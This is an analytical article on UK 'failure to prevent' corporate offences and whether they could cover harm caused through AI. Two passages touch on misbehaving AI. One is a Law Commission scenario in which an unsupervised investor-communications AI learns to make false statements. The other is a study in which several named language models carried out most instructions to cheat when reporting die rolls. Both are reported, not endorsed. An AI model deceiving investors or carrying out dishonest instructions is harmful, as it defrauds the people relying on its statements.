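# UK "failure to prevent" corporate offences as a model of liability for harm caused by AI

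## Why the UK made it a crime for a company to fail to prevent crime

A failure-to-prevent offence is a crime that an organisation commits when a person acting for it commits a listed offence, such as bribery or fraud, and the organisation cannot prove that it had proper procedures for preventing it. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone in charge took part in the crime or knew of it. Offences of this kind are in force under three UK statutes: the Bribery Act 2010, the Criminal Finances Act 2017 (for helping others to evade tax) and the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 (for fraud). A similar offence for harm caused by artificial intelligence exists only in proposals.

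Parliament turned to this model because it is hard to convict a company of a crime that requires a guilty mind. The law treats a company as a person and a court can convict it, but most serious crimes require fault, such as intention, knowledge or dishonesty, and a company has no mind of its own. The difficulty hardly arises when a crime requires no fault. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales for the government, put convictions of companies and other organisations at over 5,000 in the year to September 2020. It gave the figure in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), with a warning about the quality of the data. Many of these convictions were for breaches of environmental or trading rules that require no guilty mind. With fraud or bribery, somebody must have been dishonest or corrupt, and the courts have to decide whose guilty mind counts as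 the company's.

### The directing mind and will

Under the common law's identification doctrine, a company commits a crime requiring fault only through the people who are its "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case. The leading authority is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised a special offer on washing powder when it had only full-price packs to sell, an offence under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and Tesco had taken all reasonable precautions. It blamed the store manager, whose job was to check the display.

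The magistrates convicted Tesco, reasoning that the manager was not "another person". The Divisional Court disagreed on that point but upheld the conviction, because Tesco had delegated its precautions to the manager and the manager had not taken them. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, acquitted Tesco because the manager was too junior for the manager's acts to count in law as Tesco's own. The five judges were less clear about who would have been senior enough. Lord Reid included a person to whom the board had delegated some of its functions with full discretion, while Viscount Dilhorne looked for someone in actual control who answered to nobody else in the company.

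For decades prosecutors took the case to mean that they had to find a guilty director. The prosecution of Barclays showed that even this might not be enough. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, alleged that the bank had conspired to commit fraud through its chief executive, its finance chief and three others while raising about £10 billion from investors in 2008. In 2018 the Crown Court dismissed the charges and the High Court refused to reinstate them. Both courts had to assume that the prosecution's account was true, and still found that the bank had no case to answer. The executives could negotiate with investors, but the board and its finance committee had kept the power to conclude the deal, and their approval was not a formality. Lord Justice Davis held that the bank could be liable only if the executives had "entire autonomy to do the deal in question".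 Four of the individuals later faced proceedings of their own, which ended in acquittals, so no fraud was proven, but the rule itself alarmed critics.

The identification doctrine favours large companies. In a firm with one director, a director who lies about a deal also has full authority over it, so the firm is guilty. In a large bank, a proposal passes through executives, committees and a board, who share the authority and the knowledge, so there may be nobody with both a guilty mind and full authority over the deal. Good governance makes this worse, because a board that scrutinises its executives has not given them autonomy. In a 1993 case against Tesco, the court did not believe that Parliament had meant a big company to go free where a shopkeeper working alone would be found guilty. The Law Commission concluded that leaving so many offences to the identification doctrine nonetheless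 had this result.

Davis defended the doctrine as giving a degree of certainty, but the Law Commission doubted this because the result in Barclays had depended partly on witness statements about who could decide what. The Commission also conceded that whether the doctrine is "too narrow" is not an empirical question, since some people see the board as the company itself.

### Three Acts in thirteen years

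Failure-to-prevent offences do not require prosecutors to identify a directing mind. Jeremy Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, points to an early example, a 1990 waste-disposal offence that punished a failure to take reasonable measures against other people's breaches. The modern form of the offence began with bribery. In its 2008 report *Reforming Bribery*, the Law Commission proposed that a company should commit an offence if it negligently failed to prevent bribery on its behalf.

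Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, which came into force in July 2011, made it an offence for a commercial organisation to fail to prevent bribery. The organisation is guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for it. The prosecution does not have to prove negligence, but the organisation has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such conduct.

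Section 7 soon made the law on other economic crimes look weak. Courts began to approve deferred prosecution agreements based on it. These settlements suspend a charge against a company in return for penalties and reforms, and a company has little reason to accept one unless it fears a trial. The Ministry of Justice's consultation paper *Corporate Liability for Economic Crime* raised the concern that companies faced no reasonable threat of prosecution for economic crimes other than bribery. The next "failure to prevent" offences covered tax evasion. Section 45 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017 makes an organisation guilty when a person acting for it criminally facilitates the evasion of UK tax, and section 46 does the same for foreign tax where the organisation has a sufficient link to the UK. Both sections took effect on 30 September 2017, according to the Law Society's *Criminal Finances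 Act 2017* (2025).

Fraud was the most common concern, but it took the longest to become the subject of a failure-to-prevent offence. In November 2020 the government asked the Law Commission to review corporate criminal liability as a whole. The options the Commission published in 2022 included failure-to-prevent offences for fraud, human rights abuses, the neglect or ill-treatment of vulnerable people, and computer misuse. Parliament enacted only the fraud offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, and it came into force on 1 September 2025 (Pump Court, *Failure to prevent fraud*, 2025).

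Section 199 applies only to large organisations. Of the 5.5 million businesses in the UK in 2022, only about 8,000 had 250 or more employees. There is some logic in this limit, since large firms were the ones escaping the identification doctrine, but ministers justified it on grounds of cost. Large companies have compliance departments, and the government wanted to spare more than 450,000 smaller businesses the expense. Horder objects that a small firm can commit a massive fraud, and that conduct wrong enough to be a crime should be a crime whoever commits it.

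### Vicarious liability and the senior manager rule

Parliament could have chosen a blunter solution, vicarious liability, under which an employer is automatically liable for what an employee does in the course of the job. American federal courts have applied this to corporate crime since 1909, when the Supreme Court decided *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v United States*. If an employee, however junior, commits a fraud within the scope of the job and intends to benefit the company, the company is guilty of fraud. The Court reasoned that many offences might otherwise go unpunished.

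English courts have used vicarious liability only for crimes that require no fault. Lord Morris said in the Tesco case, "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others". The Law Commission rejected the American approach as a general rule, and said that a country that adopted it would have little need for failure-to-prevent offences. Like the American approach, these offences cover crimes by junior employees and outside agents, but the company is convicted of a separate crime, its own failure to prevent theirs, and has a defence if it proves that it took proper precautions.

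The 2023 Act also widened the identification doctrine. Section 196 made an organisation guilty of an economic crime that a senior manager committed while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. A divisional head or regional leader can therefore qualify without being a director. The rule took effect in December 2023.

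Parliament has since extended the rule to any offence under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and came into force on 29 June 2026, repeals and replaces section 196. The definition of a senior manager is substantially the same. The only exception is for conduct that takes place wholly abroad and would not have been an offence if the organisation itself had done it.

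The rule applies even if nobody authorised the crime. *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (Benson, Good and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chief financial officer who makes false statements about the company's accounts. The company is guilty too, because making statements about the accounts is part of the officer's job. It cannot defend itself by pointing to its procedures for preventing crime, and the rule covers small companies as well as large ones. The manager need not have meant to benefit the company, so in that respect the rule is harsher than the American one. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), suggests that a company could be guilty of fraud because a senior manager stole from it, though it doubts that prosecutors would bring such a case. As of May 2026 they had brought no cases under section 196, so it is still unclear how far the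 rule reaches.

### Which wrong did the company commit?

The senior manager rule and the failure-to-prevent offences now overlap. When a senior manager pays a bribe to win a contract, prosecutors can charge the company with bribery or with failing to prevent it. Horder, a criminal lawyer at the London School of Economics, thinks only the second charge describes what the company did. He relies on the principle of fair labelling, which requires the name of an offence to properly represent the part the convicted person played.

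Horder gives the example of a senior manager who bribes a customer just after the board has reminded every manager of its zero tolerance of corruption. Under the senior manager rule, the company has committed bribery even though its board was sincerely forbidding it. It would be more accurate to say that the company failed to prevent the bribery, and under that offence it has a defence if its procedures were good. Horder adds that the senior manager rule gives companies a perverse reason to cover up crimes by senior managers, because the company is itself guilty of the bribery or fraud. He also finds the definition of a senior manager hopelessly vague, since a person employed to run a company's IT may manage a substantial part of its activities while setting none of its policy. The rule covered only economic crimes when Horder was writing, but it now covers all crimes, so his objections apply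 to those too.

Horder argues that corporate crime, except in the smallest firms, always involves a relation between the person who commits the crime and the people who should have stopped it. Under the identification doctrine, courts look for one person who can stand for the company, which works convincingly only when the company is one or two people. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the question is whether the board, as a body, met its responsibility for the conduct of everyone engaged on the company's business. Horder therefore considers this type of offence the natural model of corporate guilt, and he regrets that Parliament did not use the 2023 Act to apply it to serious crime more generally. Finland's criminal code already goes some way towards this by letting a court fine a company if management took part in an offence, allowed it, or did not take the care needed to prevent it.

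The objection that these offences punish a company for doing nothing, on proof of someone else's crime, seems weak as a matter of principle. In some of the earliest corporate prosecutions, English courts convicted railway companies of failing to perform their legal duties, and a duty to supervise people who act in the company's name is not unusual.

The worry that the offence will replace proof of real complicity is harder to dismiss. The Law Commission observed that "failure to prevent" suggests negligence, and will not always reflect the nature of the offending. If a whole board orders a bribe, saying that the company failed to prevent it absurdly understates what the company did. Horder answers that complicity fits badly where senior people did not know of the crime but would have known had they been more watchful. That is true, but it does not address cases where the board did know. Prosecutors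 can still charge such a company with the crime itself, and sometimes they do. The SFO's 2021 settlement with the engineering firm Amec Foster Wheeler Energy, for example, covered both conspiracy to corrupt and failure to prevent bribery. But the lesser charge is easier to prove, and Horder himself expects prosecutors to prefer it against large firms when evidence is a problem. If he is right, some companies that were accomplices will be convicted only of failing to prevent the crime.

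Horder is also less sure of a general offence by the end of his article than at the start. Since 1974, health and safety law has taken a different approach, making it an offence for a firm to expose people to risk, even if no one is harmed and no one else commits a crime. He thinks this suits fields with an expert regulator that can advise, warn and inspect firms beforehand. Outside the financial sector, economic crime has no such regulator, only prosecutors who act after the crime, and he considers failure to prevent the better fit there.

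## What triggers the offence, and whether an AI system's act can

For any of the three offences to apply, a person associated with the organisation must commit a crime, called the underlying offence. For bribery and fraud, the person must also have intended to benefit the organisation or, in some fraud cases, its clients.

| | Bribery | Tax evasion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | None | None | Large organisations only |
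| Who is associated | Anyone who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf; the law presumes that employees do | Employees, agents and others who perform such services, while acting in that role | Employees, agents, subsidiaries, subsidiaries' employees and others who perform such services |
| Underlying offences | Bribing another person or a foreign public official | Criminally helping someone else to evade tax | Listed offences, including fraud, false accounting and fraudulent trading |
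| Benefit test | Intent to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the organisation | None | Intent to benefit the organisation or the clients it serves |
| Territorial reach | Conduct anywhere, if the organisation is from the UK or does business there | UK tax: conduct anywhere. Foreign tax: a UK organisation, business in the UK or conduct in the UK | Part of the fraud, or an actual gain or loss, in the UK |

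### The elements in order

The bribery offence, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, covers companies and partnerships of any size that carry on a business. Only the fraud offence has a size threshold. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, an organisation is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. A parent company counts the figures for its whole group. A firm that uses AI in place of staff could meet the turnover and asset conditions with only a handful of employees. A start-up with few staff and little revenue would usually fall outside the offence, whatever its AI systems did. Ministers can change or remove the threshold by regulations.

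The associated person need not have a contract with the organisation. If the person is not an employee, agent or subsidiary, the court looks at all the circumstances to decide whether they were performing services for the organisation or on its behalf. The bribery offence applies that test to everyone, though a briefing on Mondaq notes that the offence presumes employees to be associated unless the contrary is shown. Acts in a person's private life do not count. This limit is explicit in the tax offences, and the Home Office reads it into the fraud offence in its guidance on the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*.

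The tax offences in the *Criminal Finances Act 2017* require a taxpayer to commit criminal evasion and an associated person to criminally facilitate it, for example by being "knowingly concerned" in it. An accountant whose honest mistake helps a client evade tax has not criminally facilitated the evasion. For foreign taxes, both the evasion and the help must be crimes in the country concerned and of a kind that UK law would treat as criminal. There is no benefit test, so a bank could be guilty even if its employee helped a client only as a favour.

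The benefit test for fraud is fairly easy to meet. The organisation need not gain anything, and benefiting it need not be the fraudster's main motive. The Home Office guidance gives the example of a salesperson who misleads customers to earn more commission. The commission depends on the company's sales, so a court can infer an intention to benefit the company too. Horder gives an example that fails the test, in which a financial adviser at a bank dupes a customer into investing in a firm the adviser secretly owns. The bank may have to pay damages, but it has not committed the offence of failing to prevent fraud, because the adviser was not trying to benefit the bank or its customer.

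Latham & Watkins' *Comparison of UK “Failure to Prevent” Offences* explains that the bribery offence covers conduct anywhere in the world by people acting for organisations with the required UK connection. The fraud offence requires a closer link between the crime itself and the UK. If a company used an AI system hosted abroad to defraud investors, an actual loss to investors in the UK would be a sufficient link.

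### Whose guilt prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors do not have to charge the associated person, but they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person committed the underlying offence. If a court has convicted the person, prosecutors can use the conviction as evidence. Otherwise, they must prove the whole offence at the organisation's trial, including what the person knew and intended.

The model therefore does not require a guilty mind at the top of the company, but somebody associated with the company must still have one. One example is fraud by false representation, the form of fraud most relevant to AI-written text. According to *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), an article by the law firm WilmerHale, a person commits it if they dishonestly make a false or misleading representation, know that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to make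 a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. To decide whether the person was dishonest, a court establishes what they knew or believed, and then asks whether ordinary decent people would regard the conduct as dishonest.

### AI systems and the firms that supply them

AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. This is the starting point of the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform. On the wording of the three Acts, an AI system therefore cannot be an associated person, even if it does exactly the work that an employee used to do. The Acts require a person to perform the services, which excludes a customer-service bot even though it might be said to perform services for a company.

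An AI system cannot commit the underlying offence either. This is especially clear for the bribery offence, which counts a person as bribing another only if the briber "is, or would be, guilty" of a bribery offence, and software cannot be guilty of anything. The law requires a person who knew that the statement was false, so it makes no legal difference whether a model has that information in some psychological sense.

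The Law Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for cases in which no person is liable for what an AI system does. It expects these gaps to arise mostly with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, which are harder to predict and control. It does not assume that the gaps will be common or that Parliament should fill every one. People and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is criminally responsible. The Commission also cites the academic M Dsouza, who thinks that criminal law can deal with AI at least in the medium term.

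The Commission's more radical suggestion is to give some AI systems legal personality. That might supply the person the offence requires, but a court would still have to decide what dishonesty means for a machine. The Commission also warns that developers could use such systems as "liability shields". It is also unclear how a court would punish a system with no money of its own.

A company that supplies an AI system is already a legal person, so it can be an associated person of the deployer, the firm that uses the system, if it provides services on the deployer's behalf. Under the Home Office guidance, supplying goods does not count, and neither does providing services *to* an organisation, as outside lawyers and accountants do. A developer that licenses a drafting tool to a bank's staff therefore seems to fall outside the definition. A vendor that runs the bank's customer chat service comes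 much closer to meeting it. Forvis Mazars' *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* describes a technology company that sells a partner's software under its own brand, and treats the partner's employees who help serve the company's customers as likely associated persons.

Even then, prosecutors must prove that the vendor or one of its people committed the underlying offence. In a Home Office example, Bank D provides clearing services for Bank C and commits a fraud that benefits Bank C's clients, with the knowledge and involvement of Bank D's senior management. An AI vendor would be in a similar position if it secretly tuned a sales assistant to mislead customers so that the deployer would sell more. If the assistant misled customers because of a flaw nobody had noticed, the vendor would not have committed fraud, so there would be no offence for the deployer to have failed to prevent.

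Long supply chains make the vendor's guilt harder to prove. Different firms may prepare the data, train the model, adapt it to a task and build the product around it. Someone at one firm may know of a flaw without knowing how another firm will use the system.

### Two false statements to investors

WilmerHale imagines a listed company that uses AI to draft a market announcement before its half-year results. The draft reports that a major project has become a profitable contract and estimates the profit, but nobody has signed the contract. The finance director knows this but thinks completion is highly likely, and approves the text without qualification, hoping to raise the share price. The director also assumes the company can blame the AI system if anyone later questions the statement. The negotiations then collapse.

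If the company is large, this can trigger section 199. The finance director is an associated person, knew that the contract was unsigned and intended to benefit the company. Dishonesty is the hard question, because the director sincerely expected the deal to go through. A jury might see the announcement as premature optimism, although the plan to blame the software would not help the director. WilmerHale regards the origin of the error as largely irrelevant, and the director would be in much the same position after approving a junior colleague's draft. Prosecutors might not need section 199, since a finance director is very likely to count as a senior manager, which could make the company guilty of the fraud itself.

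The Law Commission describes a scenario in which a company uses an autonomous, adaptive AI system to handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's investment products are more likely to persuade people to invest, and begins to make them. It writes and sends every message itself, nobody checks the messages, and no employee knows that the statements are false.

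Section 199 probably does not apply here, because there was no fraud in the legal sense for the company to prevent. The AI system is not a person, and the employees did not know of the false statements. It is not even clear that any employee made them. The investors may still have lost as much money, and the company gained as much, as if a dishonest salesperson had made the statements.

The Commission analyses the scenario under a different law, section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it an offence to induce people to enter into certain agreements by knowingly or recklessly making false statements. The Commission doubts that prosecutors could prove even recklessness, which means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The company knew that the system was making statements, but did not know about any particular one, and it might have had good reason to think false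 statements very unlikely.

The first of these points seems weak, since a person can be aware of a risk without knowing when it will materialise. The Commission's paper describes AI systems as routinely producing false information, so a manager who let one write to investors unchecked would have trouble claiming to be unaware of the possibility. The second point is stronger, because thorough testing with good results could make the risk a reasonable one to take.

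Even if prosecutors proved recklessness, section 199 would not apply, because the section 89 offence is not on the list of fraud offences in Schedule 13 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. They would have to charge the reckless person, or the company under the senior manager rule if that person was senior enough. Ministers can add offences to the list if they involve dishonesty or are similar in character to those already listed. The section 89 offence might qualify, but adding it would help prosecutors only where an associated person had been reckless.

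Fraud by false representation comes closer to filling the gap, because it is enough to know that a statement *might* be untrue. WilmerHale applies this to an employee who understands the limits of AI, recognises a real risk that a draft is misleading and approves it without checking. Prosecutors could argue that the employee knew the draft might be untrue. Training staff about AI errors strengthens a company's own procedures defence, but it also makes such knowledge easier to prove, because it is harder for a trained employee to claim to have trusted the AI.

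The same argument might apply to some unchecked systems. Suppose that a sales manager in the Law Commission's scenario receives several complaints about false claims, sees that investment is rising and leaves the system running. The manager knows that further messages might be untrue and has a dishonest reason for not stopping them. This looks much more like fraud, although prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that the manager was making the representations through the system. Without the complaints, a general awareness that AI makes mistakes would probably not be enough, because it is careless, not dishonest, to believe without checking that a system works.

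This gives companies an incentive to remove human reviewers, who can catch false statements but whose own guilt could trigger the offence. Removing them is risky, because a decision not to check might itself suggest that someone knew what a check would find. The gap is mainly in criminal law, since investors could still sue. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, expects existing contract and tort law to govern most harm caused by AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability UKJT publishes its final statement*.

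### Does delegating to AI make people less honest?

WilmerHale argues that employees find it easier to be dishonest when a machine does the drafting, and cites experimental evidence. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments across four studies. In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

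- They wrote rules specifying which number to report for each roll.
- They chose a set of honest or dishonest examples from which the machine would learn.
- They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the figures were very similar among the roughly half who did. The researchers suggest that people cheat more readily when they do not have to spell it out. The 15% figure is partly due to a strict definition, since anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating to some degree. But the result held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, and the examples also had a large effect.

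The evidence is weaker for written instructions, which are how most office workers use AI. When 390 people wrote instructions for both human and AI agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked the AI agents to cheat more than the human ones. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85%. WilmerHale suggests that the psychological distance is greatest with prompts such as "produce a positive investor update". That is plausible, but the most striking result came from people setting a dial, and writing a prompt may not have the same effect.

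The agents differed much more in how they responded. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two games, even though refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's prompt was the most effective way to stop the models from cheating. The volunteers in Köbis and colleagues' study were American and played for cents, and all four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do in a finance department.

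If the pattern carries over to companies, it affects how prosecutors prove the underlying offence. An employee whose manager asks for a misleading investor update may refuse. One who agrees may be guilty of fraud, giving prosecutors a second person whose guilt could trigger the company's liability. If the manager asks an AI system instead, prosecutors have only the manager's state of mind to prove, and an instruction to maximise investment is weaker evidence of dishonesty than an instruction to lie. However, a company that keeps its AI prompts may have a record of exactly what the manager asked for, whereas people often give colleagues dishonest orders without writing them down.

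## The procedures defence and its record in practice

Whenever a company relies on the procedures defence, its procedures have already failed at least once, so the court has to decide whether they were good enough at the time of the offence.

### What the organisation must prove

The organisation must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that its procedures more likely than not met the required standard. This is a lower standard of proof than prosecutors must meet for the underlying offence, but the defence fails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

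The Bribery Act requires "adequate" procedures. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* requires the procedures that it was "reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect of the organisation, and the tax offences use the same words. The two standards may be the same, although "adequate" sounds stricter because procedures that let a bribe through can seem inadequate. The Home Office's *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024), an assessment of the new law's costs and benefits, treats "reasonable" as no more onerous than "adequate". A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 thought that "adequate" was no stricter than "reasonable". No appeal court has ruled on the point.

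The 2017 and 2023 Acts also give an organisation a defence if it was not reasonable to expect it to have any procedures. The Bribery Act has no equivalent. This defence is unlikely to help many companies in fraud cases, because the fraud offence covers only large organisations. In its guidance on the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the Home Office accepts that a company may sometimes reasonably do nothing about a particular risk, but warns that it will rarely be reasonable not to have assessed the risks. It advises companies to record any decision to do nothing, along with the name and position of whoever authorised it.

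What is reasonable also depends on how much control the company has. It can supervise its own staff more closely than a subcontractor's, and foreign law may prevent it from using the same procedures abroad as in the UK.

### The six principles

Ministers have to publish guidance on suitable procedures. The Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010 guidance* rests on six principles, and the Home Office uses the same six for fraud. For a company that sells through agents paid by commission, they might lead to measures like these:

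- **Top-level commitment:** The board appoints a compliance chief who reports directly to it.
- **Risk assessment:** The company works out which agents have the chance and the incentive to bribe officials or mislead customers, and updates the assessment when it enters a new market.
- **Proportionate procedures:** A second person approves any unusually large commission before the company pays it.
- **Due diligence:** The company checks who owns an agent's business before hiring the agent, and puts anti-fraud terms in the contract.
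- **Communication:** Sales staff receive training on the frauds they are most likely to meet, and know how to report a concern.
- **Monitoring and review:** Auditors test a sample of payments to agents, and the company changes its controls if they find problems.

The guidance is advisory. A court will consider whether a company followed the principles, but a company that chose different measures can still establish the defence. Following the guidance exactly does not protect a company that ignored an unusual risk in its own business. An out-of-date risk assessment may be enough to defeat the defence. The Fraud Advisory Panel notes that a company also cannot rely on its annual statutory audit alone.

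This flexibility suits a law that covers banks, hospitals and builders. But a company cannot know in advance that it has done enough, so it needs to learn from decided cases, and there are very few.

### Convictions and settlements

Almost all the completed cases concern bribery, and most of the large ones ended in deferred prosecution agreements.

| Company | Date | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
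| Standard Bank | November 2015 | Deferred prosecution agreement | US$25.2m in penalty and surrendered profit, plus US$7m compensation |
| Sweett Group | February 2016 | Sentence after a guilty plea | £2.25m |
| Rolls-Royce | January 2017 | Deferred prosecution agreement, also covering other offences | £497m, plus costs |
| Skansen Interiors | March 2018 | Conviction by a jury | None |
| Airbus | January 2020 | Deferred prosecution agreement | €991m, the UK share of a €3.6bn settlement |
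| Ultra Electronics | May 2026 | Deferred prosecution agreement | £10.1m, plus £4.8m costs |

Neither Standard Bank nor Sweett, a construction consultancy, defended its procedures at trial. Standard Bank entered into the UK's first deferred prosecution agreement. Its sister bank in Tanzania had paid US$6 million to a local firm with links to officials, to help the two banks win the job of raising money for the Tanzanian government. Standard Bank had left it to the sister bank to check that firm. Sweett admitted failing to prevent a subsidiary from bribing an insurance executive to win work on a hotel in Abu Dhabi.

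Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, relied on the procedures defence. Its managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to a client's project manager to win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive found out, stopped a further payment and had the company report the matter to the police. Prosecutors still charged the company, which had since stopped trading.

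Skansen argued that a small firm in one open-plan office did not need elaborate procedures. It had policies requiring honest dealing, its contracts prohibited bribery, and its payment controls had helped to stop the last bribe. Prosecutors replied that it had no specific anti-bribery policy, no evidence that it had trained its staff and no record of responding to the Bribery Act. The jury convicted, but jurors do not give reasons, so nobody knows which of these failings mattered most. The company had no assets, and the judge imposed no punishment.

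Ultra, a defence group with more than 4,000 employees, had much more on paper, including a compliance programme. From late 2009, employees bidding for an airport contract in Oman discussed budgeting for a "fixer" who could deliver a "knockout blow". After winning the contract, a joint venture that Ultra controlled paid about £1.3 million to a local consultancy. The company and the SFO agreed that some or all of this money was meant for an official. The case also covered suspected bribery over two contracts in Algeria, which Ultra did not win.

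Mr Justice Hilliard (2026) approved the agreement in *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings*. The SFO had treated Ultra's prevention measures as pointing towards lesser culpability, but still rated its culpability as high because the conduct involved government officials and lasted a long time. Hilliard gave particular weight to Ultra's new owners, managers and staff. The company has since hired a chief compliance officer, cut its use of intermediaries and commissioned an outside risk assessment.

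The settlement came eight years after Ultra first reported to the SFO. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026), it was the SFO's first deferred prosecution agreement in five years.

### The cases waiting for trial

The next test of the "adequate procedures" defence may be the prosecution of United Insurance Brokers, a London firm that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged in April 2025 with failing to prevent bribery. Clifford Chance's *Prosecution for failure to prevent bribery may bring further clarity* (2025) describes allegations that the firm's intermediaries in the United States paid about US$3 million in bribes to officials in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016. The reinsurance contracts at stake were worth US$38 million, according to the SFO's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent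 bribery*. If the firm contests the charge, this will be the first SFO prosecution for the offence to reach a jury, since the Crown Prosecution Service brought the Skansen case. MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* reports that the court has set the trial for June 2027.

The tax offences had been in force for almost eight years before the first prosecution, which is against Bennett Verby, a Stockport accountancy firm, over an alleged fraud on research and development tax relief. Foot Anstey's *Failure to remember* puts the alleged fraud at £16 million. Six people, including a former director, face related charges. None of the defendants entered a plea at a hearing in August 2025, and the trial is due to start on 27 September 2027 (Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025)).

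Tax officials have looked at many more cases than they have brought. By the end of 2025, HM Revenue and Customs had 11 live investigations and 32 possible cases under review, and had rejected another 126, according to ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2026). Some investigations have uncovered other offences, so the single charge is not their only result.

Nobody has yet reported a prosecution or settlement under the fraud offence. Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026) found none almost a year after the offence took effect. In response to a freedom of information request, the Serious Fraud Office (2026) would neither confirm nor deny that it had opened any investigations. This short record means little, because the offence covers only frauds committed since September 2025 and large investigations take years.

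Prosecutors may also need the fraud offence less than Parliament expected. In a review of the offence's first year, Clifford Chance argues that they will often find the senior manager rule easier to use because it has no benefit test. Deferred prosecution agreements are available for only a limited list of offences, so a company that reports a senior manager's crime may be unable to settle, which could discourage the self-reporting on which the SFO relies. The SFO updated its self-reporting guidance in October 2026 and now lets companies contact its general counsel by email (Prickett, 2026, *UK SFO strengthens guidance on corporate self-reporting for fraud, bribery, and corruption*).

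### Do settlements leave the standard undefined?

Critics complain that companies must meet a standard that the courts have hardly explained, and the Ultra case supports them. The company conceded that its procedures were inadequate, so Hilliard did not have to decide what would have been adequate, and he made no findings of fact. Other companies can study the reforms that Ultra made afterwards, but those show what satisfied the SFO after years of suspected bribery. A company with a less serious history might have a good defence with far more limited procedures.

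Settlements also leave the underlying offence untested at trial. The SFO has charged no individuals in the Ultra case, and some of the individuals concerned deny involvement. WilmerHale observes that a company accepting in negotiations that there was a bribe is very different from prosecutors proving it to a jury. A list of settlements can therefore make these offences look easier to prove than they are.

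Companies still have good reasons to settle. A trial is slow and public, and a convicted company can lose government contracts, which is a serious threat to a defence contractor like Ultra. In the UK, a conviction for failing to prevent bribery does not automatically exclude a company from public tenders, but authorities can still choose to exclude it, and other countries have their own rules.

Clifford Chance hopes that the United Insurance Brokers trial will clarify what "adequate" means. It might, but the jury would not give reasons for its verdict, just as the Skansen jury did not. Other companies would learn more from the judge's directions or from an appeal. Any guidance would also concern procedures from 2013 to 2016, when most companies had little experience with the defence.

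### Are companies just buying paperwork?

Another complaint is that the defence rewards companies for having policies rather than for behaving well. The best evidence is the Skansen case, in which new management stopped a bribe and went to the police, but the company could not produce the training records and dedicated policy that a larger firm's compliance department would have had ready.

Ultra's case suggests the opposite, because its compliance programme did not save it from a penalty. The SFO has also tried to discourage box-ticking in its guidance on evaluating such programmes. The law firm CMS explains that policies and controls do not automatically make a programme effective, and that the SFO wants to know how they affect "conduct on the ground". Together, the two cases suggest that a company is unlikely to succeed without good records, but that records alone will not be enough. This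 still favours large companies, which can afford to document everything, though the fraud offence, at least, exempts small firms.

### More compliance work, or less crime?

Supporters of the model reply that its purpose is to change how companies behave, so the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of its success. If the threat of prosecution leads a company to check its agents and one of them decides not to pay a bribe, there will be no case to count. In *Failure to prevent*, the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC calls the model an opportunity rather than a burden. The House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that the bribery offence was "particularly effective".

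There is reasonable evidence that the offences have made companies do more compliance work, but it is much harder to show that they have reduced crime. The committee relied on the opinions of its witnesses, many of whom thought the Act set an example for other countries. These opinions were informed, but nobody has a reliable count of bribes before and after 2011 to check them against.

When the government introduced the fraud offence, the Home Office expected it to cost business £874 million over ten years, mainly for training, and to produce few extra court cases. It hoped the offence would reduce fraud, but did not have enough evidence to put a monetary value on that benefit.

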